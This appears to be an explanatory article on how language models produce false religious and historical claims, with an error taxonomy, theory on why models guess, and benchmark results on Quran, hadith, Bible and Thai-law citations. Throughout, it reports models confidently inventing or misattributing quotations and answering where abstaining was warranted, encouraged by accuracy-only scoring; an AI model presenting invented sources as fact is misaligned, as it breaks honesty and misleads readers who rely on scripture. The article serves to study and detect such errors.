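# False religious and historical claims by language models, and how specialists detect them

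## What counts as a false religious or historical claim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People ask them about scripture, doctrine, religious law and the past, and the replies mix true and false statements in the same confident tone. A reply may misquote a verse, attribute a teaching to a church that rejects it, or date an institution centuries too early. Scholars of religion and historians named most of these mistakes long before computers existed.

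On 16 September 2023, the morning of the Jewish new year, Rabbi Josh Fixler of Congregation Emanu El in Houston played his congregation a recorded sermon on the ethics of AI, in what sounded like his own voice. He then told them that a model had written the text and another program had cloned his voice. An AI researcher, Muhammad Ahmad, had helped him train the model on his old sermons. The text credited Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and jurist, with the line "The highest degree of wisdom is benevolence". In a footnote to the published sermon, Sinai and Synapses' *Ask the Rabb-AI*, Fixler says that he searched for the line and that, to the best of his knowledge, Maimonides never said it. He still had no source when he reworked the sermon as an article, eJewishPhilanthropy's *The rehumanizing project*. Eli Tan, in *Can God speak to us through AI*, judged that a casual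 listener would have taken the line as authentic. Even the phrasing sounds like Maimonides, who ranked charity in eight degrees.

### What a hallucination is

Such a claim is usually called a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This definition excludes abstention, where a model declines to answer or admits that it does not know. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, apply this exclusion strictly because an admission of doubt, unlike a confident error, warns the reader. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. A published "hallucination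 rate" may therefore include cautious answers.

A single test can define hallucination narrowly for some answers and broadly for others. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of models on Islamic law, scores refusals separately and never flags them as hallucinations. It flags a partly correct answer only if the answer contains an invented or misattributed detail. But it flags every incorrect answer, including any reply that fails to address the question, so it counts an evasive answer as a hallucination even if the answer invents nothing.

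Whether a claim is false also depends on the reference it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when a user asks where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is correct about the world but wrong according to the passage. The paper's definition therefore specifies the reference $W$ (a text, a database or the known facts) and a rule $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, a truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ labels each claim $c$ in the set of separate claims $C(y)$ as true, false or unknown. The answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of these claims is false.

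Under that definition, one bad claim is enough to fail a long and otherwise accurate answer. Fixler's quotation is harder to classify, because Maimonides wrote a great deal in Hebrew and Arabic, and failing to find the line there doesn't prove that he never wrote it. Liu and colleagues would mark as unknown any claim that nobody can evaluate. The looser wording, "false or unsupported", covers such claims and seems right for quotations, because anyone who quotes an author owes the reader a source.

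### The dispute over the word

Around 2000, computer vision researchers used "hallucination" as a favourable term for adding plausible detail to a blurred image. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, trace how the word came to mean an error. They collected 333 definitions through fourteen databases and found no agreement among them. They also relay two objections from psychiatry: a language model has no senses and so cannot misperceive anything, and the metaphor links a software fault to the symptoms of people with schizophrenia. Two of the proposed replacements, "confabulation" and "delusion", are also medical terms, so the second objection applies to them too. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk without regard for truth.

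El Ganadi (2026), who works in Islamic studies and Arabic librarianship, proposes replacing "hallucination" with "AI-induced error" in *The Illusion of Knowledge*. She argues that "hallucination" makes the failure sound like an occasional malfunction, when a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. The word also makes an invented saying of Muhammad sound like a quirk, when a scholar would see a serious breach of method. She notes that in March 2026 the on-screen warnings of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots mentioned errors or inaccuracy, and none used the word "hallucination".

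Her term covers ungrounded, fabricated or otherwise inaccurate output that reads plausibly. Other researchers mean almost the same thing by "hallucination", so changing the term would affect tone and responsibility more than which answers count. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too settled to replace. Kim and colleagues also keep it, though they cite an earlier survey of researchers in which 40.46% preferred "fabrication". That word has a drawback for religious and historical texts, because specialists need it for one particular error, a quotation or source that does not exist.

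### Three kinds of claim

Religious questions tend to mix claims that have to be checked against different sources. A claim about what a text says can be checked word for word against the text. A claim about what a tradition teaches has to be checked against that tradition's own creeds, law books and recognised teachers. Tests of language models do not measure whether the teaching itself is true.

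Buddhism has four noble truths. For a news report on AI in religious life, Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, told Hani Richter about a chatbot "Buddha" that claimed there were five. A marker can call that answer false without having an opinion on whether craving causes suffering, as the second truth asserts.

Some religious teachings are also claims about historical events. The Gospels narrate the crucifixion of Jesus, while most Muslims have read Quran 4:157 as denying it. Historians ask a separate question, whether the Romans crucified him, and most accept from the surviving evidence that they did. A model that replies to "What does the Quran teach about the crucifixion?" with the historians' conclusion has given the wrong answer to that question, even if the conclusion is true.

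### Texts, schools and sources

A canon is the list of books that a community accepts as scripture. Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include the Book of Tobit and the Protestant canon does not, so whether the sentence "Tobit is not in the Bible" is true depends on which Bible the speaker means. Translations also differ in wording. Paul's chapter on love ends with the word "charity" in the King James Version of 1611 and with "love" in most modern English versions, and neither is a misquotation. El Ganadi notes that the Arabic word *fitna* can mean temptation, trial, sedition or civil unrest, depending on context. Anyone who checks quotations therefore needs a reference corpus, which is an agreed text or collection to check them against. For translated words, this must be a named edition.

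The Quran has 114 chapters and 6,236 verses by the count used in *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a test of models on Islamic knowledge. Muslims believe it is the verbatim word of God, so quotations of the Arabic must be exact. A hadith is a report of what Muhammad said, did or approved. It consists of the chain of narrators who handed the report down (*isnad*) and the report itself (*matn*). Hadith scholars sort reports into four main grades: *sahih* (authentic), *hasan* (good), *da'if* (weak) and *mawdu'* (fabricated). Sunni Muslims, the majority, rely mainly on six collections, while Shia Muslims use other books.

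The fourth grade, *mawdu'*, can be confused with the errors of language models. A *mawdu'* hadith is a human forgery, often many centuries old, that scholars can look up in the books that record it, while a hadith made up by a model is in no book.

The four major Sunni schools of Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh), the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, accept one another as valid but sometimes rule differently. One question in the test by Abdelaal and colleagues is about saying the five daily prayers in congregation. The Shafi'i school considers this a duty of the community as a whole, the Hanbali school a duty of each individual, and the Maliki school a recommended act. A grader whose answer key listed only one of these rulings would mark the other two wrong.

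Christians have set down shared beliefs in creeds, which are short formal statements such as the Nicene Creed. They belong to denominations, which are organised bodies with their own teaching and discipline. Historians distinguish primary sources, which come from the time or people under study, from secondary sources, which are later works about them.

### Six kinds of error

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
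|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The quotation, source, person or event does not exist | A verse cited as Quran 115:3, when the Quran ends with chapter 114 |
| Misquotation | The passage is real and the wording is wrong | "Money is the root of all evil" for 1 Timothy 6:10, where the King James Version has "the love of money" |
| Misattribution | Real words or a real position go to the wrong author, book, school or period | Crediting Voltaire with the line about defending to the death another person's right to speak, which his biographer Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote in 1906 |
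| False consensus | A disputed claim appears as agreed by all scholars or believers | "All Muslim jurists hold that each man must pray in congregation" |
| Tradition-flattening | A question about one tradition gets the teaching of another, or a vague average of several | Telling an Eastern Orthodox reader that the Creed has the Holy Spirit proceed from the Father "and the Son", which is the Western wording |
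| Anachronism | An idea, word, object or institution appears in a period to which it does not belong | The apostle Paul preaching from the New Testament, a collection that no church had yet assembled |

These six categories do not cover every error. A mistaken date for a church council, for example, is just a factual error. The categories also overlap. Al-Tabari's classical commentary on the Quran lists several reported interpretations of a verse and records who held each one. El Ganadi warns that a model may merge them into a single account. That is tradition-flattening, and if the model also claims that the commentators agree, it is false consensus as well.

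Some errors begin with a false premise, an untrue assumption built into the user's question, which a sound answer should correct. In a classic example from psychology, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues use the same term for questions that a model gets wrong in one wording and right in another with the same meaning. They call an error a confabulation if it persists through every rewording with no admission of doubt. In their trials, the labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases, so asking a question once is not enough to tell the two apart.

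### Hard cases

Fixler's quotation looks like a fabrication, but it resembles "The highest wisdom is kindness," a saying that Spirituality & Practice, a website of devotional quotations, credits to Berakhot 17a, a page of the Talmud. In standard translations of that page, the rabbi Rava teaches that the goal of wisdom is repentance and good deeds. The sermon's line is a misquotation and a misattribution if it descends from Rava's saying through loose paraphrase, but a fabrication if the model assembled it from common sermon vocabulary. The wording alone doesn't show which happened, so an honest marker would write "no source found" and list the places searched.

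"God helps those who help themselves" is not in the Bible, though many people believe it is. Benjamin Franklin printed a version in his almanac for 1736, and the idea is much older. A model that introduces it with "as the Bible says" has misattributed a real proverb, not fabricated one. If the user asks which book of the Bible contains it, the question has a false premise, and the correct answer is that none does. A model that gives a chapter and verse anyway has made a second mistake, which a marker should count separately.

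*Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition for programs that detect hallucinations, warns that an answer about Islam can be mostly right and still give a wrong verse number, quotation or attribution. IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* (2026), which comes from another competition, handles this by splitting each citation into the Quranic verse, the text of the hadith, the isnad (chain of transmitters) and the claimed source. Under this scheme, a correct verse with the wrong number counts as an accurate quotation with a small misattribution. The marker still has to be sure that the number is wrong. "The Lord is my shepherd" opens Psalm 23 in the Hebrew numbering and Psalm 22 in the Greek and Latin one, so a model that cites Psalm 22 may be following an older Catholic Bible.

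The saying "Seek knowledge, even as far as China" circulates widely as a hadith, but scholars disagree about how unreliable the attribution is. Al-Bayhaqi, an eleventh-century hadith scholar, called its text well known and its chains of transmission weak. Ibn al-Jawzi, a century later, included it in his collection of fabricated reports. A weak grade means that the chain gives too little ground for attributing the saying to Muhammad, but it doesn't show that he never said it. A model that quotes the saying accurately still presents a false consensus if it states flatly that the Prophet said it. A sound answer names the grade and the scholar who gave it. Failing every answer that mentions a weak hadith would be too strict, since many Sunni scholars have allowed such reports in moral exhortation while refusing to base law on them.

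The Donation of Constantine is a forged decree in which the fourth-century emperor Constantine supposedly gave Rome and the western provinces to the pope. It probably dates from the eighth century, and the humanist Lorenzo Valla exposed it as a forgery in 1440. A model can quote the document accurately but misattribute it to Constantine and the fourth century, an error that a check of the wording alone would miss. Whether an answer that cites the Donation is false depends on what the answer uses it to prove. The document is a primary source on the early medieval papacy and its ambitions, but it is worthless as evidence of what Constantine gave away.

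## Why models state such errors with confidence

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. In post-training, developers use example answers, ratings and tests to turn it into an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages contribute to confident errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

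### Facts that appear only once

The paper's argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this, because it gives each statement a probability, and those above a set threshold can be counted as valid. The paper proves that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting them. Sorting is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, but hard for birthdays, because a person's name gives no clue to which of 365 dates is right.

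For arbitrary facts of this kind, the paper derives a lower limit on errors from the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, which is the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of responses that are wrong, $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

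Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a large sample consists of items that appear only once, about a fifth of further draws will be things the sample doesn't contain. When a pretrained model is asked about a fact missing from its training data, it usually guesses, because it imitates text in which people answer questions.

If the training text holds 10,000 statements of when minor bishops took office, and 2,000 of them concern bishops whose date appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 0.20. The paper's rough version of the theorem, which it illustrates with birthdays, predicts errors on at least 20% of these questions. The exact version guarantees nothing here, because it subtracts a third term of 0.90, which is larger than 0.20. If the text instead held 100 million statements of dates for minor clergy, officials and writers of every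 kind, with the same share of one-offs, the third term would shrink to 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model would err on at least 18% of questions. For a small specialist field, the theorem gives a reason to expect errors but no guaranteed rate.

The theorem also assumes error-free training text, a single correct answer in a single wording, and users who ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. Real conditions are mostly worse, because historians ask about obscure people far more often than the web mentions them, and the web repeats plenty of false sayings. However, the theorem also treats the right answer as random, which is sometimes too pessimistic. Catholic custom placed the consecration of bishops on Sundays or apostles' feasts, so a model that had learned the custom could guess a consecration date better than chance.

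Kalai and colleagues also prove that, in the same setting, a calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate near or below the singleton rate, so a model could in principle learn repeated facts almost without error. The lower limit on errors applies only to calibrated models, which pretrained models tend to be. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

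### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain more often, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

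They propose that each question should state a penalty for errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, although the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2. A model that is 60% sure which Church Father wrote a sentence can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ and should answer.

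*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports tests of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. One test added a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Without the safeguard, and with a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

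This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence that they taught the models to guess with confidence, because the experiment didn't train the same model under both rules. The negative scores also suggest that a new scoring rule won't be enough, since the models still answered too often when told the penalty for an error.

More reasoning doesn't seem to fix this either. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on simulated command-line tasks. Models with extended reasoning hallucinated in 5.9% to 21.0% of cases and standard models in 26.3% to 56.5%, though the reasoning models were also allowed much longer outputs. But on questions that called for an admission of uncertainty, the rate stayed between 60% and 85% regardless of how much the models reasoned.

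Post-training can strengthen a particular falsehood. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined 39 multiple-choice questions whose options included both the truth and a statement the model had invented earlier. Before training, the model chose the truth 27 times and its invention 8 times. After one pass through the training data, the counts were 15 and 14. The experiments used general reading and trivia questions, so it is still unclear whether post-training would also strengthen an invented hadith.

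### Why rarity does not explain misquoted scripture

Famous scripture is common in training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) lists a King James passage from Deuteronomy among the sequences that freely downloadable models had memorised most strongly. For text repeated this often, the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no useful limit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for book and article references, which models often invent even though real ones recur in catalogues and CVs. They suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

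The same may be true of scripture. *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (Best of AI, 2024) summarises a blogger's December 2024 test in which Llama 405B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet recalled Bible passages accurately, while smaller models often mixed up translations or invented text. Abdelaal and colleagues found a 66.8-point spread between models on questions about the Quran, one of the most widely available Arabic texts online. They could not establish which models had trained on the study's source texts, so differences in exposure may still explain some of the spread.

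Rarity probably matters more for traditions with fewer texts online. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models write stories in Urdu. All three reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare". They kept almost nothing of the original plots of works from the Urdu canon, and where they had no source to draw on, they made up a story from the words of the title. The study takes this as confirmation that the canon is missing from the training data, but that is an inference from the models' output. If it is right, models could do just as badly with the life of a regional saint or the catechism of a small sect.

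A rival explanation for errors in well-known scripture is that the model has learned several correct wordings of the same verse from different translations, and it starts in one and finishes in another. The mixed translations in the blogger's test fit this explanation, but wording that looks mixed can come from a single translation. For example, "For now we see in a mirror, darkly" looks like a modern translation crossed with the King James "through a glass, darkly", but it is the exact wording of the American Standard Version of 1901.

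Some errors do not come from blending existing translations. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) compared published English translations of Buddhist texts in Pali with new ones by GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In one verse, the speaker says that when angry he does not praise his own virtues. Three published translators, GPT-5.5 and Gemini all use "virtues". Claude wrote "unworthy things" and Grok "unrighteous things", and the study marks both as major errors. None of the three published versions has anything similar, so blending them could not have produced the mistake, but misreading the Pali *dhammāni* as its opposite, *adhammāni*, would produce it.

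The Quran's formulaic style may be another reason. *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (2026) counted 1,030 Quranic verses, 16.5% of the total, that share their first four words with at least one other verse. "O you who believe" opens 88 of them. A model that begins a verse with this phrase could confuse dozens of authentic continuations, and the style is so regular that an invented one would sound right. The count did not involve testing a language model.

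*Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary* (2026) provides the closest evidence from models. Two Arabic models, Fanar and ALLaM, answered questions about words in the Quran and hadith with access to retrieved dictionary entries. Most of their errors came from confusing the target with a similar phrase or with a word that differed only in its vowel marks.

Loose paraphrases in sermons and devotional books, and false attributions repeated online, could have a similar effect. Kalai and colleagues list false training text as a separate cause of error, outside their theorem. Such text is the obvious explanation when a model repeats a popular mistake, such as crediting the Bible with "God helps those who help themselves". To test any of these explanations properly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different texts, for example one translation against a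 dozen, and compare their quotations, which none of these studies did. Observed errors give some support to the idea that models confuse similar passages, but the effect of paraphrase is still a guess.

### How far invention has fallen

The strongest models now invent very few citations in at least one field, Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) put 500 questions from Thai court cases to 33 models and checked every statute section they cited. The results below are from November 2026, and the models answered from memory, without a search tool.

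| Model | Invented citations |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4 of 4,489 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B-A3B | 53.0% |

Akarajaradwong and colleagues counted 19,815 invented citations across all 33 models. Of these, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law. When given a search tool, the proprietary models used it and invented almost no citations, but several small models rarely or never called it and still invented up to 23.8% of theirs.

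A model that invents nothing can evidently still cite the wrong section of law, just as it can quote a genuine verse for a point the verse doesn't support. The study compared each model's citations with the court's, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a model misses a section and when it adds one the court did not use. Answering from memory, the large providers' models scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Some of the sections they added were related law and did little harm.

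Software shows much less progress. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five models for code and found that between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the software packages they named did not exist. The best model in a 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The five models are weaker than those at the top of the Thai table, so the two results don't conflict, but they show that a low rate for one class of model in one field may not hold elsewhere.

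Figures for history are much worse, though they come from older or smaller models. *HalluScore* (2026), a set of difficult questions in Arabic, reports hallucination rates on history of 90.42% for Noon, 84.17% for Fanar and 83.33% for OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025. Across the whole set, many models failed on the same questions. Grok 4 and its reasoning version shared 66.8% of their errors, while GPT-5 made fewer errors and shared fewer of them. Learning from much the same text, with the same gaps and popular mistakes, would explain why models share errors.

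No known count like the Thai one covers patristics (the study of the early Christian writers known as the Church Fathers) or archival history for models as strong as Claude Fable 5.1. Both fields would be harder to test than Thai law, whose statutes form a closed list of 106,041 numbered sections with dated texts, so a program can look up almost any citation. Akarajaradwong and colleagues excluded citations they could not confirm or rule out using the list.

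That category would be large in patristics. Many works survive only in fragments or in translation, medieval copyists put Augustine's name on sermons he never wrote, and editions number the same chapters differently.

Archives are harder still, because a letter in an uncatalogued box may appear in only one footnote in one monograph, which makes it the kind of one-off fact the theorem covers. If a model cites that letter with a plausible shelfmark, the marker cannot check the reference in any database, and someone has to write to the archive.

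## Misquoted scripture and invented sayings

Scripture is far easier to check than an archive because the Quran and the Bible each fit in one small computer file, and a marker can search a standard edition in seconds. Many users also ask about scripture. lifePR's *70 Millionen Anfragen mit Glaubensbezug pro Woche auf ChatGPT* reports figures from OpenAI for September 2025 to September 2026, with about 70 million faith-related queries a week, 22 million of them about scriptures. Almost half of the Christian queries concerned particular Bible verses.

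### The IslamicEval test

*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed count of misquotations of Islamic texts. It describes a competition for programs that catch false quotations. To create test material, the organizers put 251 Arabic questions on law, Quranic commentary and general teachings to six language models. The prompt asked for an answer "citing evidence from the Qur'an and Prophetic Hadiths", which encouraged models to invent a hadith when they could not recall a relevant one. The same models may misquote less often in ordinary conversation, where they are not pressed for proof texts.

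Three linguists from Egypt with expertise in Arabic and Islamic studies marked the answers. They highlighted every passage that a model presented as a verse or a hadith and labelled it correct or incorrect, checking hadiths against the six main Sunni collections. For each incorrect quotation, they supplied the full text it seemed to correspond to, or wrote "Wrong" if they could find none.

The markers failed a quotation for a single wrong word or vowel mark, or for a missing part of a verse. But they did not check chapter or hadith numbers, or whether the quotation was relevant to the question, so they could mark a misnumbered or irrelevant quotation correct.

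Only one person marked each answer. The organisers then reviewed the marks for the 77 questions used in the competition, but had not yet released a revised version of the other 174 when they published. They count 1,506 answers, six for each question, although one model failed to answer five questions.

| Model | Verses quoted | Verses correct | Hadiths quoted | Hadiths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
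| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.06% | 654 | 59.33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.01% | 467 | 63.17% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65.33% | 372 | 38.17% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.72% | 83 | 26.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.86% | 55 | 1.82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 4.77% | 564 | 0.53% |

All six models are small, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the table doesn't show how well the leading commercial models of 2026 would do. Size doesn't explain the gaps between the six, since ALLaM is the smallest, yet the slightly larger Llama got only 3 of 564 hadiths right. Training text probably explains them better, because ALLaM and Jais were built for Arabic and the Fanar team in Qatar had fine-tuned (further trained) the two Gemma versions.

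The percentages also don't show how many false quotations a reader would see. ALLaM produced 266 wrong hadiths and Qwen3 only 54, because Qwen3 quoted so few hadiths.

Retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, raised the fine-tuned Gemma's score by 16.7 points on verses and 25 points on hadiths. With retrieval, its answers were also much longer, averaging 742 words instead of 153, and quoted three times as many verses. The number of wrong verses therefore rose from 190 to 294, while wrong hadiths fell from 230 to 172. Mubarak and colleagues do not explain why the model still got 18% of its verses wrong when it was given passages. It may have cut long verses short, which the markers counted as errors, or quoted some from memory.

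### How many answers were free of error

ALLaM's 84% sounds respectable until one considers whole answers. It quoted 1,104 verses in 251 answers, or about 4.4 in each. If every verse had the same chance of being right, and errors were independent of one another, the chance that an average answer contained no misquoted verse would be

$$0.8406^{4.4} \approx 0.47$$

Fewer than half the answers would quote every verse correctly. ALLaM also averaged 2.6 hadiths an answer, and the chance that an answer gets all its verses and hadiths right is only about $0.47 \times 0.5933^{2.6} \approx 0.12$.

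Errors are probably not independent, though. A question about fasting calls for famous verses that appear often in a model's training data, while an obscure question may call for several that rarely appear there. One error can also lead to another, because a model chooses each word based on those it has already written. If errors cluster in this way, more answers contain no errors than if the same number of errors occurred independently.

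Variation in the number of verses per answer has the same effect. If half the answers quoted one verse and half quoted eight, the average would be nearly the same, and about 54% of the answers would have no errors even if errors were independent.

The published totals are consistent with a wide range for the share of ALLaM's answers that had no wrong verses. The model got 176 verses wrong. If each was in a different answer, 75 answers, or 30%, had no wrong verses. If they were all in answers where every quoted verse was wrong, they would fill about 40 answers of average length, leaving 84% with none. Finding the actual share would require a count of errors for each answer.

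### Finding, judging and correcting quotations

The competition divided checking into three tasks: finding the quotations in an answer, judging whether each is accurate, and correcting those that are not. The organisers compared each result with a baseline, the score of a program that makes the same simple assumption every time.

| Task | Best team | Best score | Baseline | What the baseline assumes |
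|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Burhan AI | 90.06 F1 | 36.17 F1 | The answer contains no quotations |
| Judge | TCE | 89.82% | 70.00% | Every quotation is correct |
| Correct | HUMAIN | 68.18% | 67.52% | No wrong quotation can be corrected |

F1 combines the share of a program's highlighted text that really is quotation with the share of the real quotation that it highlights. The organisers calculated F1 letter by letter for verses, hadiths and everything else, then averaged the three scores so that ordinary prose, which makes up most of an answer, would not dominate the result.

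Burhan AI reached 87.10 with a small fine-tuned OpenAI model and 90.06 with a system that could also write and run code. Isnad AI built its training examples by wrapping genuine texts in stock phrases such as "God Almighty said". It scored 66.97 overall and only 48.94 on hadiths. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that lists of rules and patterns cannot capture the many ways models phrase and distort quotations.

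TCE's program searched the reference corpus for the passages closest to each quotation, matching shared words for the Quran and short strings of letters for hadiths. A language model then compared the quotation with these passages, word for word for the Quran and more leniently for hadiths. The program made wrong judgements about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the baseline. This error rate doesn't separate false quotations accepted as genuine, which would mislead a reader, from genuine ones rejected.

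A program that labels every error uncorrectable scores 67.52% on the correction task, the baseline for this test, so the markers had found no original for about two thirds of the wrong quotations. Most of the errors were therefore closer to fabrication than to misquotation.

A correcting program has to leave invented quotations alone and repair misquotations of real passages. Suppose 68 of 100 wrong quotations have no original. A program that writes "Wrong" every time scores 68. Another program repairs 20 of the 32 misquoted passages but also replaces 20 of the inventions with genuine verses that the model was not quoting. It also scores 68, from 20 repairs and the 48 inventions it left alone.

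A correction earned credit only if it matched the complete reference text, apart from a few default vowel marks that the organisers removed before scoring. A program that identified the right hadith but copied a slightly different version of it received no credit. HUMAIN's program tried exact matching first and then looser comparisons of wording and meaning, but it still had trouble with rare hadiths.

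HUMAIN barely beat the baseline. The published percentages fit a test of 308 wrong quotations, so its margin would be about two quotations. Burhan AI, the only other team listed for this task, scored 66.56%, slightly below the score from assuming that nothing can be corrected.

Mubarak and colleagues infer that developers should prevent false quotations while a model is writing, for instance through retrieval, rather than rely on correcting them later. That seems right, but retrieval also has to find the right passage.

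In a second part of the competition, eight teams searched 1,266 Quranic passages and 2,254 hadiths for answers to 51 new questions. The best program scored 0.3351 on mean average precision, a measure that reaches 1 only if a program ranks all the relevant passages first. Some questions had no answer in either source, and a program earned full credit for those only by returning no passages.

Three specialists labelled each passage as answering the question or not. Their agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.283 for the Quran and 0.235 for hadiths, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. There is no such figure for the judgements of the models' wording, because only one marker judged each answer.

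### Why hadith is harder than the Quran

Every model in the test quoted hadiths less accurately than Quranic verses, and every team was also less accurate at finding and judging them. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the Quran being compact and standardised, while the hadith collections are far larger and vary more. The search task's 2,254 hadiths came from an abridgement of just one of the six books, *Sahih al-Bukhari*, that leaves out most repetitions and nearly all the narrators.

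Authentic hadiths also exist in several wordings. *Sahih al-Bukhari* opens with "Actions are only by intentions", and a later chapter repeats it without "only" and with "intention" in the singular. A program that compares a quotation with a single version will reject genuine wordings, but one that allows such differences may accept a sentence that no narrator transmitted.

A hadith that survives only outside the six collections, for example in the *Musnad* of the ninth-century scholar Ahmad ibn Hanbal, could also fail a check against them, even if the model quoted it perfectly. Shia hadiths would usually fail too.

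HUMAIN and Burhan AI scored higher at correcting hadiths than verses, although Mubarak and colleagues describe results on the Quran as consistently better. HUMAIN scored 75.74% on hadiths and 62.21% on verses, and Burhan AI scored 67.65% and 65.70%. Perhaps more of the wrong hadiths were pure inventions, for which the right answer was "Wrong". If so, the higher score reflects how many hadiths the models had made up and is a poor measure of how well the programs could repair a misquoted one.

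### Exact recall of the Quran

*Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content* (Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reproduced Quranic verses exactly. Most small open models, which anyone can download, did so less than 1% of the time. The best commercial models did so up to 69% of the time.

The gap between that 69% and ALLaM's 84% doesn't show that a small Arabic model quotes the Quran more accurately than the best commercial ones, because IslamicEval let the models quote any verses, including familiar ones, while a test that asks for particular verses does not. Exact match also gives zero to both a verse with one wrong letter and a wholly invented verse, so a rate below 1% doesn't mean that 99% of the output was invented.

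Alghifari and colleagues then gave small models a tool for looking up verses in a database, and accuracy rose above 95%, a result they call preliminary. The fine-tuned Gemma with retrieval got only 82% of its verses right. The tasks differ, but the gap would make sense if the database returned one exact text for the model to pass on, since a search by topic returns several passages and the model must choose one and copy it. The important step for accurate quotation may be to keep the model from retyping the verse.

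### How often models misquote the Bible

The most widely repeated figures on how often language models misquote the Bible come from Bobby Gruenewald, founder and chief executive of YouVersion, a Bible app with more than a billion downloads. In an early 2026 interview, reprinted in Australian Prayer Network's *AI's Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%*, he said that the best model misquotes scripture at least 15% of the time, even in the popular translations that are most common online. He said some models misquote it as much as 60% of the time.

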